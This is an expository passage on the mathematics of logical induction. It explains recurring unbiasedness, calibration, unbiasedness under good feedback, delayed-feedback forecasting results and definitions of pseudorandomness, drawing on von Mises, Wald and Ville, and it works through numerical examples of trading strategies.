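Every sentence with a positive weight has a price between a and b, so $A_n$ also lies between a and b. Since 0 is a limit point of the bias, the bias tends to 0 along some infinite sequence of days $n_1 < n_2 < n_3 < \dots$, and the distance from $F_n$ to the interval [a, b] tends to 0 along the same days. For example, if the average price in the class from 79 to 81 cents is 80.3 cents on one of these days and the bias is 0.004, the frequency of truth is 79.9%.

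Any infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 has a convergent subsequence (the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem). We apply this to the values of $F_n$ on the infinitely many days when it is close to the interval, because these values might not converge themselves. For example, the frequency could be near 79% on some of these days and near 81% on others. The limit of the subsequence must lie in [a, b], so $F_n$ has a limit point there. If the whole sequence $F_n$ converges, its limit is that same point.

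Kusum derives calibration from unbiasedness in the same way for a predictor of binary sequences, and explains why the weights have to depend on the forecasts. In a plain average, forecasts that are too high in one range can offset forecasts that are too low in another.

### Why the obvious trader fails

To prove Recurring Unbiasedness, suppose that a logical inductor's prices stay too low, meaning that for some positive rational ε and some day N, the bias is below −2ε on every day from N on. The obvious way for a trader to profit is to buy $w_n$ shares of $\phi_n$ each day. Once all the outcomes of the first n days are known, the trader will have gained more than 2ε per unit of weight, and the total weight grows without limit.

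But the outcomes may come very late. For example, a market might price every sentence at 40 cents in a sequence where the first three of every five sentences are true, while the deductive process settles the nth sentence on day 10n. (A logical inductor would learn such a simple pattern, but the example keeps the arithmetic easy.) With equal weights, the bias is −0.20 at the end of every group of five and more negative in between.

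By day 1,000 the obvious trader has paid 400 dollars for 1,000 shares. The deductive process has settled 100 of the sentences, of which 60 are true. In a plausible world where the other 900 are all false, the trader's net worth is 60 − 400 = −340 dollars. By day 10,000 its worst plausible net worth is −3,400 dollars. On average, five shares eventually pay out a dollar more than they cost, but the trader buys new shares much faster than the old ones pay out. Its worst plausible net worth therefore has no lower bound, so by the definition it does not exploit the market.

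If every outcome arrived within, say, 30 days, this trader would do well enough, because it would never hold more than 30 undecided shares. But the theorem must also hold for sentences about Ackermann digits, where the wait for an outcome grows too fast for any efficient algorithm to keep up.

### Bets of one share at a time

The proof in the appendix of *Logical Induction* replaces the obvious trader with an infinite sequence of small ones. For each day k from N on, one trader does nothing until day k, then buys $\delta_k w_n$ shares of $\phi_n$ on each day n, where $\delta_k = \varepsilon/(k+1)$, until its purchases total exactly one share. It always reaches that total, because the weights have an infinite sum, and it can never lose more than a dollar.

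The trader buys only a tiny amount each day because the assumption is about the average bias since day 1, so prices can still be too high for long stretches. Suppose ε = 0.05, the weights are all 1, the first 1,000 sentences are 50 cents too cheap on average, and the next 1,000 are 20 cents too expensive. On day 2,000 the bias is −0.15, still below −0.10 as assumed. A trader that started on day 1,001 and bought its one share within a few weeks could lose money.

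The trader in the proof buys only 0.05/1,002 of a share per day, so it takes 20,040 days, until day 21,040, to buy one share in total. The bias is still below −0.10 on that day, so one share of every sentence up to then would have gained more than 2,104 dollars. The first 1,000 sentences account for at most 1,000 dollars of this, so more than 1,104 dollars come from the days on which the trader was buying. At 0.05/1,002 of a share per day, the trader gains at least about 5.5 cents.

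The general calculation is the same. Let m be the last day on which trader k buys anything. Its eventual gain is at least

$$\delta_k \sum_{i \le m} w_i \cdot (\mathrm{Thm}_\Gamma(\phi_i) - \mathbb{P}_i(\phi_i)) \;-\; (k+1)\,\delta_k \;>\; 2\varepsilon - \varepsilon \;=\; \varepsilon.$$

By assumption, the sum over days 1 to m is more than 2ε times the total weight up to day m. The purchases add up to one share, so $\delta_k$ times that weight is at least 1, and therefore $\delta_k$ times the sum is more than 2ε. However, the trader did not trade before day k and may have had to cut its last purchase short. This affects fewer than k + 1 days, and each changes the result by at most $\delta_k$, so the correction is at most $(k+1)\delta_k = \varepsilon$.

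Each small trader therefore buys one share and is certain to profit by at least ε, though possibly after an enormous wait. To combine infinitely many of these traders without piling up debt, we can use a general lemma from Garrabrant and colleagues. They say that a trader has an ε return on investment if its final net worth is at least ε times the number of shares it ever trades, in every world consistent with the theory. Suppose one efficient algorithm can run a series of such traders, where the kth trader does nothing before day k and trades $\alpha_k$ shares in total, and the numbers $\alpha_k$ are market-generable. Then, by the lemma, $\alpha_k$ must tend to 0 if the market is a logical inductor. But here $\alpha_k$ is 1 for every k from N on, which is a contradiction.

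The lemma's own proof pools the traders under a common budget of one share. Call a trader *open* until the pool has verified that its profit is safe. Trader k then operates at the scale

$$\beta_k = 1 - \sum_{i < k,\ i \text{ open}} \beta_i\,\alpha_i,$$

which is whatever part of the budget the open traders have left over. If the traders were small, several could be open together. In this proof each of them trades a full share, so the first one uses up the whole budget. Traders that would start while it is open get a scale of 0, and the next to act is the one that starts on the day when the first is no longer open. The result is a series of rounds, with one share in each.

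The pool can close a round before all of its sentences are settled. It does so when at most ε/3 of a share is left to buy and, in every plausible world, the shares bought so far are worth at least 2ε/3 more than they cost. The remaining purchases can lose at most ε/3, so the round is guaranteed a profit of at least ε/3. Every round eventually closes, because it involves only finitely many sentences and the theory decides all of them.

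In the market that charges 40 cents, with ε = 0.05, the first three rounds look like this if the pool can check its profits instantly:

| Round | First purchase | Shares bought per day | Last purchase | Round closes | Eventual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day 1 | 0.025 | day 40 | day 280 | 20 cents |
| 2 | day 280 | 0.00018 | day 5,899 | day 43,380 | 20 cents |
| 3 | day 43,380 | 0.0000012 | day 910,999 | day 6,699,930 | 20 cents |

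The first round cost 40 cents, and each true sentence in it brings in 2.5 cents. The round closes on day 280 because the 28th sentence is the 18th true one, which brings the total to 45 cents. The last sentence in the round is not settled until day 400.

The pool never has more than 40 cents at stake in this market, while the obvious trader could be down nearly 15,000 dollars by day 43,380. The pool earns very slowly, but exploitation has no deadline by definition. To verify that a round is profitable, the pool has to look up proofs and work out the prices it paid, which can take far longer than the time it has on any one day. Without a deadline, it can run the check in the background, a few more steps each day, and start the next round when the check succeeds.

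In general, the pool's net worth never falls below −1 dollar in any plausible world, and each closed round permanently adds at least ε/3. Its net worth therefore grows without limit, and it exploits the market. But the pool is an efficient trader, and no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor. The argument doesn't require knowing N and ε. If the bias did stay below −2ε, a trader with the right values written into its program would exist, and that is enough for a contradiction. The same argument, with a trader that sells shares where this one buys them, shows that the bias cannot stay above 2ε.

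### Why the bias need only return to zero

Together, these two results rule out a bias that eventually stays on one side of zero by a fixed margin. For every ε > 0, the bias is above −ε on infinitely many days and below ε on infinitely many days. The bias might settle near zero, but it might also swing between large positive and large negative values.

If the bias keeps swinging between positive and negative, it has to pass close to zero each time, just as a swinging frequency of truth has to pass through the price class. This is because when the total weight is 1,000, the next sentence can move the bias by at most 2/1,000, and later steps are smaller still. So 0 is a limit point of the bias.

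The argument goes no further, because a swinging bias gives the small traders nothing reliable to profit from. Suppose a market charges 50 cents for every sentence of a sequence that comes in blocks. In some blocks 80% of the sentences are true, in others 20%, and no efficient method can predict which it will be. Each block after the first is three times as long as everything before it, and its outcomes arrive only after it has ended. If the first blocks happen to alternate, the bias develops as follows:

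| Sentences so far | True in the latest block | True so far | Frequency of truth | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| 400 | 20% | 140 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
| 1,600 | 80% | 1,100 | 0.69 | −0.19 |
| 6,400 | 20% | 2,060 | 0.32 | +0.18 |
| 25,600 | 80% | 17,420 | 0.68 | −0.18 |

With ε = 0.05, a round that begins around day 1,220 buys until about day 25,600. About 68% of the share it buys turns out to be true, so it gains 18 cents. A round that begins around day 300 stops buying near day 6,400 and loses 18 cents. A trader cannot tell in advance whether a round will gain or lose, and sooner or later the pool starts a losing one. That round never shows a safe profit, so it stays open forever and takes up the whole budget, and no later round begins. The pool has lost less than a dollar, but its winnings have stopped growing, so it does not exploit the market.

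The clusters of Ackermann digits behave like these blocks, but with larger swings. If a market prices such sentences at 50 cents, no efficient trader can detect an error in time to exploit it, so a theorem derived from the absence of profitable traders cannot rule out the swings.

Kusum's predictor sees each outcome before it makes the next forecast, so a bettor always knows how much it has won and can stake a small fraction y of its wealth each time. Kusum shows that after a total weight of W the average error is at most A/(yW) + y in either direction, where A is a constant that depends on y. If A were 10 for y = 0.01, the average error would be at most 0.02 from the time the total weight reached 100,000. A similar result holds for logical inductors on subsequences spaced so widely that each outcome is known before the next sentence comes up.

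### Biases that the theorem allows

A bias can persist if only a slow test would reveal it. Let the nth sentence be the claim that the $2^n$th binary digit of π is a 1. As far as anyone knows, computing this digit takes time exponential in n. If the digits look random to every efficient method, a good price is 50 cents. A test that could spend about $2^n$ steps on day n would compute the digit and select exactly the true sentences, on which the bias is −0.50. Recurring Unbiasedness does not apply to this selection, because the weighting is not market-generable.

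One could build a market that no exponential-time trader exploits, and it would pass tests of this kind. But a computable market cannot pass every computable test, at least if the theory is strong enough to describe the market. Each self-referential sentence $\chi_n$ is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. On days when the price is below 50 cents, the bias is below −0.50, and on the other days it is at least +0.50. At least one of these two sets of days is infinite. So any such market has a bias of at least 50 cents, in one direction or the other, on an infinite subsequence that a computer could pick out from the prices alone.

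Both of these tests jump at exactly 50 cents, and a market-generable weighting has to vary continuously with the price. The theorem still has a strong consequence for these sentences. Use the continuous weights

$$w_n = \mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}(\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n) < 0.5), \qquad \delta_n = 2^{-n}.$$

A day gets positive weight only if the price is below 50 cents, in which case the sentence is true, so the bias under this weighting is always below −0.50. If the weights had an infinite sum, 0 would be a limit point of the bias, which is impossible, so their sum is finite. A day gets full weight whenever the price is more than $2^{-n}$ below 50 cents, so the price can be that low on only finitely many days. The same argument with $\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}(\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n) > 0.5)$ bounds the price from above. From some day on, a logical inductor's price for $\chi_n$ is therefore within $2^{-n}$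 of 50 cents. The sharp tests still separate the true sentences from the false ones perfectly, but the prices they distinguish are almost identical.

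## Unbiasedness when outcomes are known in time

In the block examples, the bias could keep swinging because a trader had to place thousands of bets before learning how the first one turned out. If a trader learns each outcome before placing the next bet, it can control its losses much more easily. The bias then has to converge to zero, which is a stronger guarantee.

### Good feedback

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the waiting time with a deferral function, which is a function f on the positive integers such that f(n) > n for every n and some algorithm computes f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). Because the time limit depends on f(n) rather than n, a deferral function can grow extremely fast. For example, $2^n$ and Ack(n,n) both qualify. The limit ensures that a trader can compute on any day m whether m is a value of f.

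Suppose f is a strictly increasing deferral function and a weighting gives positive weight only to days f(1), f(2), f(3), and so on. The weighting allows *good feedback* if an algorithm can compute the truth value of $\phi_{f(n)}$ in time O(f(n+1)). An efficient algorithm can then work out whether each chosen sentence is true by the time the market has to price the next one.

For example, let $\phi_m$ again be the claim that the $2^m$th binary digit of π is a 1, and suppose that computing the Nth digit takes N steps. The first chosen day is day 2, and the next chosen day after each chosen day m is day $2^m$.

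| Chosen day | Sentence to price | Digit it is about | Chosen sentences with known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $\phi_2$ | 4th | none |
| 4 | $\phi_4$ | 16th | $\phi_2$ |
| 16 | $\phi_{16}$ | 65,536th | $\phi_2, \phi_4$ |
| 65,536 | $\phi_{65{,}536}$ | $2^{65{,}536}$th | $\phi_2, \phi_4, \phi_{16}$ |

An outcome counts as known by a given day if an efficient algorithm could have computed it by then, even if the deductive process lists the proof much later. On day 65,536, the outcomes of $\phi_{17}$ to $\phi_{65{,}535}$ are all still unknown, so someone who had bet on every sentence would have 65,519 open bets. Someone who had bet only on the chosen days would have none.

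Good feedback adds something only when the gaps between chosen days are this large. If each chosen day were at most the square of the one before, an algorithm could compute the truth value of $\phi_m$ in time polynomial in m. Provability induction alone would then push the diagonal prices of the chosen sentences towards 0 or 1.

Any efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences has a subsequence with good feedback. One can build it by choosing a sentence, counting the steps that a search through all proofs takes to prove or disprove it, and skipping at least that many days before choosing the next. This works even for the Ackermann digits, although the chosen sentences are extremely far apart.

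### Unbiasedness From Feedback

The theorem is as follows. Let $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ be an efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences, and let w be a market-generable divergent weighting. Suppose there is a strictly increasing deferral function f such that w is zero on every day that is not a value of f, and the truth value of $\phi_{f(n)}$ is computable in time O(f(n+1)). Then the market's bias under this weighting converges to zero:

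$$\mathrm{Bias}_n \approx_n 0.$$

Recurring Unbiasedness guarantees only that the bias comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. When outcomes are known in time, the bias converges to zero, even if the frequency of true sentences does not converge.

The calibration guarantee is stronger as a result. If we give weight only to chosen sentences with prices between a and b, every limit point of the frequency of truth lies in [a, b], whereas Recurring Calibration guarantees only that at least one does.

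The weights can also depend on earlier outcomes, because an efficient algorithm can compute those outcomes in time. For instance, the weights could pick out only the chosen sentences that come right after three true ones. If there are infinitely many such sentences, the market's average error on them also tends to zero, so a logical inductor cannot keep underrating sentences that follow three true ones.

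Garrabrant and colleagues also prove the theorem for combinations of sentences. For example, if the combination is $\phi_i - \psi_i$, the average price difference between the two sentences approaches the average difference between their truth values.

### Betting a fraction of one's wealth

For the proof, suppose that the bias is below −3ε on infinitely many days, for some rational ε between 0 and 1/6. The trader that exploits this starts with a notional wealth of 1 dollar. On the ith chosen day it buys

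$$\beta_i = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{Wealth}_i \cdot w_{f(i)}$$

shares of $\phi_{f(i)}$. On the next chosen day it sells them at the market price, adds the gain or loss to its wealth, and uses the new total to decide the size of its next bet.

In the following example, ε is 0.05, all the weights are 1, and the resale price is exactly 1 dollar for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. The truth values exceed the prices by 0.1 on average.

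| Bet | Wealth before | Shares bought | Price | Truth value | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 0.0500 | 0.50 | true | 1.0250 |
| 2 | 1.0250 | 0.0513 | 0.40 | false | 1.0045 |
| 3 | 1.0045 | 0.0502 | 0.30 | false | 0.9894 |
| 4 | 0.9894 | 0.0495 | 0.40 | true | 1.0191 |

A share costs at most a dollar, so no bet can lose more than 5% of the trader's wealth. The wealth stays positive, so the trader cannot lose more than its initial dollar in any plausible world. This bound relies on the trader selling its shares, because after the sale its profit no longer depends on which plausible world is the real one, even if the deductive process has not yet settled the sentence.

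Each bet multiplies the wealth by 1 + v, where v is 0.05 times the difference between truth value and price. It is easiest to follow the natural logarithm of the wealth, which grows by log(1 + v) per bet. For v between −1/2 and 1/2,

$$\log(1+v) \ge v - v^2.$$

If the truth values exceed the prices by 0.1 on average, v averages 0.005, and $v^2$ is never more than 0.0025. The log wealth then grows by at least 0.0025 per bet on average. After 4,000 bets it has grown by at least 10, so the trader's wealth has grown by a factor of at least $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

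The factor of 22,000 is a cautious estimate that applies to any prices and outcomes with the same average difference, in any order. If the four bets in the table repeated 1,000 times, the trader would end up with about 167 million dollars. But with the digits of π above, the trader would place its 4,000th bet on day $2^{2^{2^{\cdots}}}$, a tower of 4,000 twos.

### What the full proof adds

The trader in *Logical Induction* cannot rely on selling at exactly 0 or 1 dollar, but provability induction ensures that its resale prices approach these values. On each chosen day, an algorithm determines whether the previous chosen sentence is true. It writes down that sentence if it is true, or "1+1=2" if it is false. Every sentence on this list is a theorem, so the prices on the list approach 1 dollar. A similar list of refutable sentences shows that the resale prices of false sentences approach 0.

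From some day on, then, resale prices are within ε of the truth values. An error of this size can cost the trader up to ε per share, and the $v^2$ term can cost it another ε. When the bias is below −3ε, the truth values exceed the prices by more than 3ε on average, so more than ε is left. Since the trader buys ε shares per dollar of wealth and unit of weight, its log wealth on those days is at least

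$$\varepsilon^2 \sum_{j<i} w_{f(j)} - C,$$

where the constant C covers the early days with inaccurate resale prices. For an average difference of 0.1 we can take ε to be about 1/30. The guaranteed factor after 4,000 bets is then about 85 instead of 22,000, before subtracting C.

The example also assumed that prices were too low on average throughout, but the proof assumes this only on infinitely many days. Suppose the bias is −0.15 when the total weight is 1,000, +0.15 at 10,000, and −0.15 again at 100,000. A trader that buys one share each time is first 150 dollars ahead, then 1,500 dollars behind, then 15,000 dollars ahead. If the swings continue, its losses grow without bound, so it does not exploit the market.

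With exact resale prices, a trader who starts with one dollar and bets 5% of its wealth has at least $e^5$ (about 148) dollars at the first of these points, less than $e^{-75}$ dollars at the second, and at least $e^{500}$ dollars at the third. It can't lose more than its starting dollar, but its later peaks have no upper limit.

This trader exploits the market, so the bias of a logical inductor cannot fall below −3ε infinitely often. By the same argument, using a trader that sells where this one buys, the bias cannot rise above 3ε infinitely often. Both hold for every small ε, so the bias converges to zero.

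### Why late outcomes are harder

The same strategy would be reckless on the clusters of Ackermann digits, where a block of 10,000 sentences depends on a single digit. A trader that bought shares that could pay out up to 5% of its wealth on each sentence, at 50 cents a share, would stake 250 times its wealth on that digit.

To be safe, the trader would have to spread one small stake over the whole block. The block would then count as one bet in the trader's wealth but as 10,000 in the bias, so a large swing in the bias would no longer imply a large profit.

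A fixed delay does not cause this trouble. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) considers a series of statistical tests in which the result of test t arrives at time t + d + 1. The method splits the series into streams so that each result arrives before the next test in its stream. If d is 2, three streams are enough: tests 1, 4, 7, ...; tests 2, 5, 8, ...; and tests 3, 6, 9, .... Each stream has something like good feedback, and together they include every test. If the delays keep growing, no fixed number of streams is enough.

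*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) contains an exact bound for a fixed delay. The method forecasts an interval for a quantity such as temperature and aims to miss a fraction α of the time. It widens later intervals after a miss and narrows them slightly after a hit, with a step size η. If the outcomes lie in a range of width b and arrive τ steps late, the observed miss rate after T forecasts differs from α by at most

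$$\frac{b + \tau\eta}{\eta T} = \frac{b}{\eta T} + \frac{\tau}{T}.$$

With a range of 20 degrees, a step size of 0.01 and 100,000 forecasts, the first term is 0.02. A delay of 10 steps adds only 0.0001. The practical drawback is that corrections come later. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), which covers forecasts 5 to 40 minutes ahead, notes that a longer forecast horizon makes the method less responsive when conditions change quickly.

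Delays can also grow, if they do so slowly enough. In *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) study a doctor who predicts whether patients have a disease and learns the answer only at a later visit. They want the doctor's forecasts to be multicalibrated, meaning that the average error tends to zero under every test in a given class. These tests resemble market-generable weightings because they may depend on the patient and the forecast.

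As far as Farina and Perdomo know, they are the first to study this problem with delays. For tests that are linear in a fixed set of features, their bound on the total error after T forecasts is proportional to

$$\sqrt{T + \sum_{t \le T} d_t},$$

where $d_t$ is the delay of the tth outcome. The average error vanishes if the delays add up to much less than $T^2$. Delays that grow like √t pass this test. Delays proportional to t do not, because their sum is proportional to $T^2$.

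Clusters fail the test even if each digit becomes known as soon as its block ends. The latest block contains about 0.9T sentences, and their average delay is about half the block's length, so the delays add up to roughly $0.4T^2$. The bound on the total error is then proportional to T, so it does not show whether the average error shrinks.

### Delays without limit

With delays like these, the problem is more fundamental than the choice of method. Garrabrant and colleagues, in their paper on unbounded delays, studied a forecaster that predicts the results of large computations after seeing the results of smaller ones. They used random outcomes because forecasts of a coin flip can be compared with its true probability, whereas it is unclear what the correct probability for a distant digit of π would be.

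The usual standard in such problems is *regret*, the forecaster's total error minus that of the best rival on some list. A forecaster is consistent if its expected regret per prediction tends to zero. In the earlier example, where each coin is predicted ten times as often as the one before, no forecaster can be consistent against two rivals, one that always predicts heads and one that always predicts tails.

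To see this, suppose the forecaster's average probability of heads for some coin is at most 50%, and the coin lands heads. The forecaster's average squared error on that coin is then at least 0.25. More than nine tenths of all predictions so far concern this coin, so the forecaster's average squared error over all of them is at least 0.225. As before, the gambler who predicts heads has an average squared error of at most 0.1.

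The regret per prediction is therefore at least 0.125. Garrabrant and colleagues give 0.15, apparently because they also count an error of 0.25 on each earlier prediction. If the forecaster leans towards heads and the coin lands tails, the other gambler wins by as much. With fair coins, one of these two cases occurs infinitely often with probability 1, whatever the forecaster does. Even a forecaster who always gives the correct probability of 50% fails this standard, so it is a poor way to judge forecasters when outcomes arrive so late.

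Their algorithm, EvOp, applies the remedy of well-spaced predictions. To compare two forecasters, it finds a prediction on which they clearly disagree and waits for the outcome before looking for their next disagreement. It adds up the differences in their errors, with a small allowance in favor of the forecaster being rated so that bad luck does not count too heavily against it. It then rates each forecaster by its worst result against any other and copies the one with the best rating.

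With one comparison per coin, the gambler who predicts heads beats the 50% forecaster by 0.25 when the coin lands heads and loses by 0.75 when it lands tails. After 100 comparisons, the 50% forecaster is ahead by 25 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so the gambler has almost no chance of still being ahead. But the first 100 coins involve more than $10^{99}$ predictions.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that EvOp converges to the best possible forecasts on any subsequence where some forecaster on its list makes them, provided all the outcomes eventually arrive. They also bound the time this takes when the list is finite and its members keep disagreeing. The bound comes from repeatedly applying a function that combines the growth of the delays with the time between disagreements. If this function takes n to $2^n$, five applications starting from 1 give $2^{65{,}536}$.

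The result does not cover a list whose best member is good but not optimal, and it does not apply directly to mathematical sentences, whose truth values are fixed. Extending it to them would require a definition of a fixed sequence that looks random to every forecaster with limited computing time, and Garrabrant and colleagues did not yet have a satisfactory one. A classical definition by the logician Per Martin-Löf counts a fixed sequence as random if it passes every computable test that a truly random sequence would pass. This is too strict here because it excludes the digits of π, which a program can compute.

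## When a sequence counts as unpredictable

Garrabrant and colleagues' paper on unbounded delays left open what it means for a fixed sequence, such as the Ackermann digits of π, to look random to a forecaster with limited time. *Logical Induction* answers this in terms of frequencies, and its answer depends on the market.

### Pseudorandom sequences

Let S be a set of divergent weightings. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of decidable sentences *pseudorandom with frequency p over S* if, for every weighting w in S,

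$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i \cdot \mathrm{Thm}_\Gamma(\phi_i)}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i} = p.$$

The frequency of truth must converge on every subsequence that S can pick out, and always to the same number. Usually S is the set of all market-generable divergent weightings. Two of them are enough to separate three familiar sequences:

| Sequence | Frequency on all days | Frequency on even-numbered days | Pseudorandom? |
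|---|---|---|---|
| The Ack(n,n)th digit of π is a 7 | 0.1 (assumed) | 0.1 (assumed) | yes, if the assumption holds for all weightings |
| True at every second place | 0.5 | 1 | no |
| Clusters | swings between about 0.09 and 0.91 | swings in the same way | no |

The second sequence fails because selecting the even-numbered days picks out exactly the true sentences. Clusters, in which each block of sentences depends on one Ackermann digit, fail because their frequency of truth doesn't converge, even though nobody can predict them. The definition therefore excludes some sequences that ought to count as unpredictable, and a weaker version below includes them.

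Genuinely random sequences satisfy the definition. If independent tosses of a coin with probability p of heads determined the truth values, and each toss stayed hidden until its day was over, the sequence would be pseudorandom with frequency p with probability 1. Garrabrant and colleagues mention this case to show that the definition is reasonable, but their theorems do not cover it, because they require a background theory whose axioms an algorithm can list, and no algorithm can list the results of infinitely many coin tosses.

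The condition is only assumed to hold for π. There is no accepted proof even that a tenth of all decimal digits of π are 7s. Such a proof would not establish the condition, because the Ackermann digits are such a small part of the expansion that they could all be 7s without affecting the overall frequency. There is also almost no direct evidence. With the usual version of the Ackermann function, the first three Ackermann digits are the 3rd, 7th and 61st after the decimal point, which are 1, 6 and 5, and the fourth is too far along to compute. People believe the assumption because the computed digits of π show no pattern and nobody knows a shortcut for computing later ones.

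### Unpredictability relative to a market

Market-generable weightings may depend on prices, so a sequence can be unpredictable relative to one market and predictable relative to another. Let $\phi_n$ again be the claim that the $2^n$th binary digit of π is a 1, which no efficient program is known to check. If a logical inductor resists even exponential-time traders, its diagonal prices for these sentences approach a dollar when they are true and zero when they are false. The weighting

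$$w_n = \mathrm{Ind}_{0.01}(\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) > 0.5)$$

then picks out the true sentences, with at most finitely many exceptions, so the frequency of truth under it is 1. Relative to this market, the sequence is not pseudorandom. An efficient algorithm can write down the formula for $w_n$ without being able to compute the digit, because the market has done that work in setting its price.

The same sequence can be pseudorandom with frequency 1/2 relative to another logical inductor that prices the same sentences near 50 cents and whose other prices contain no information about these digits.

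The definition of unpredictability uses the market's own prices, but it isn't circular, because it doesn't require those prices to be right. A badly designed market could charge 30 cents for every claim that an Ackermann digit is a 7, and the sequence of claims could still be pseudorandom with frequency 10% relative to that market. A logical inductor's diagonal prices do converge to the frequency, by a theorem called Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies. If they were too low by some fixed margin, such as a cent, infinitely often, a market-generable weighting could select such days. The bias under that weighting would eventually stay below zero by a fixed margin, which contradicts Recurring Unbiasedness. The same argument rules out prices that are too high.

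### Von Mises's collectives

Defining randomness by stable frequencies goes back to the applied mathematician Richard von Mises. In 1919 he proposed that probability theory should study random sequences, which he called collectives, much as geometry studies lines and planes. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen (2009), in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, state his two axioms for coin tosses. The frequency of heads must converge to some number p, and it must converge to the same p on every infinite subsequence that a *selection rule* picks out. A selection rule must choose each toss without using its result, though it may use the results of earlier tosses. It could select the prime-numbered tosses, or those right after heads, but not the tosses that land heads.

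The sequence 0101010101... satisfies the condition on overall frequency but fails the condition on subsequences. Von Mises thought of the subsequence condition as a ban on gambling systems. His evidence that collectives exist was the experience of all the people who had invented systems for beating casinos and had lost in the long run.

In his early papers, he did not specify exactly which rules he allowed, and he could not allow all of them. For any sequence, some set of places contains exactly the heads, and "select the places in this set" is formally a rule that ignores the results. If such rules counted, the only collectives would be those with frequency 0 or 1. In the 1930s, Abraham Wald solved this problem by allowing only countably many rules, such as those expressible in a given logical system. A random sequence fails the test for any one rule with probability zero. The probability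 that it fails at least one of countably many tests is therefore also zero, so it passes all of them with probability one.

Wald also wanted an explicit construction. Bienvenu and Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, explain it for finitely many rules and a frequency of 1/2. At each place, look at which rules select it. The first time a given combination of rules comes up, write 0, the next time write 1, then 0 again, and so on. With two rules, "select even-numbered places" and "select places right after a 1", the sequence begins like this:

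| Place | Selected by | Earlier places with the same combination | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neither | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | even | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | neither | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | both | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | neither | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | even | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | after a 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | even | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | neither | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | both | 1 | 1 |

Within each combination, zeros and ones alternate. There are four combinations, so zeros never outnumber ones by more than four overall, or by more than two on the even-numbered places. The frequency of ones therefore tends to 1/2 on the whole sequence and on every infinite subsequence that either rule selects.

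In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church defined the allowed rules as exactly the computable ones. His definition, like Martin-Löf's later one, excludes every sequence in the theory of logical induction, because a computable rule can search for proofs and select the true sentences. Market-generable weightings are a much weaker set of tests, because the algorithm that generates them doesn't have time to finish that search.

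Von Mises came close to this weaker idea when he remarked that the fifth digits in a table of logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 10,000 look roughly like a collective, although anyone can compute them. Bienvenu and Shen speculate that he had in mind sequences that satisfy his second axiom only for simple rules, but they caution that the remark is isolated and that it is hard to tell what he meant.

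### Ville's objection

In 1939 Jean Ville showed that sequences with stable frequencies can still violate other laws of chance. For any countable family of selection rules, there is a sequence in which ones have limiting frequency 1/2 in every infinite subsequence the rules select, but never outnumber zeros in any initial segment of the full sequence. Wald's construction has this feature because each 1 is paired with an earlier 0 selected by the same combination of rules.

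If there are infinitely many rules and they join one at a time, an old rule might select only one place at each stage, always together with the newest rule. Every combination would then be new, and the old rule would select only zeros. *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville* (Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein) avoids this by ignoring the later rules at a place until the earlier ones have selected enough places without them. At level $i$ of the construction there are at most $2^i$ combinations, but each rule already in use selects at least $3^i$ places, so the share of unmatched zeros among those places tends to zero.

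A fair coin does not behave like this, because by the law of the iterated logarithm, the number of heads in n tosses exceeds n/2 by nearly $\sqrt{(n \ln \ln n)/2}$ (about 1,150 when n is a million) for infinitely many n.

Ville concluded that one should test sequences with gamblers who can vary their stakes but never go into debt. He called the record of such a gambler's capital a *martingale*. A sequence fails the test if the gambler's capital grows without limit. A gambler who knows that the ones never outnumber the zeros can always achieve this. If the lead of the zeros tends to infinity, the gambler can bet a fixed small amount on 0 every time. Otherwise, the lead returns infinitely often to some smallest value d, and from some point on it never falls below d. After that point, whenever the lead equals d, the next term must be a 0, so the gambler can bet on 0 without risk. The gambler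 doesn't know d or that point in advance, but can divide the starting capital among all possible combinations of the two.

Pseudorandomness over market-generable weightings also constrains only frequencies, so the objection applies to it. Suppose the nth toss of a coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4}n^{-1/4}$. The frequency of heads tends to 1/2 on every subsequence one can select without seeing the results. But after a million tosses, tails are ahead by about 21,000 on average, with a standard deviation of only 1,000, and from some toss on they stay ahead.

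A trader could exploit this difference. If a market charged exactly 50 cents for such sentences every day, and the deductive process settled each one a day later, a trader who sold one share a day would be about 10,500 dollars ahead after a million days. To prevent this, a logical inductor has to price them slightly below 50 cents, for example at about 49.2 cents on day one million. These discounts shrink to zero, so the prices can still converge to 50 cents. Ville's objection therefore doesn't affect Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies, which concerns only the limit of the prices.

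### Pseudorandomness in cryptography

Cryptographers use "pseudorandom" differently. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator stretches a short, randomly chosen secret key into a much longer string, say 128 bits into a million. The generator is secure if no efficient program can tell its output from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage.

In cryptography, the randomness comes from the key, and security concerns the probability that an attack succeeds over all keys. A sequence of mathematical sentences is fixed and has no key, and the definition of pseudorandomness for such a sequence concerns only its limiting frequencies.

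Cryptographic tests can also check properties other than frequencies. For instance, a program could check whether ones ever outnumber zeros in the first 10,000 bits. Truly random bits fail this check only about 0.8% of the time, so the program would easily recognize a sequence of Ville's kind. The output of a generator has to look like fair coin tosses, whereas a pseudorandom sequence of sentences may have any frequency p, such as 10%.

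### A computable sequence that one market cannot predict

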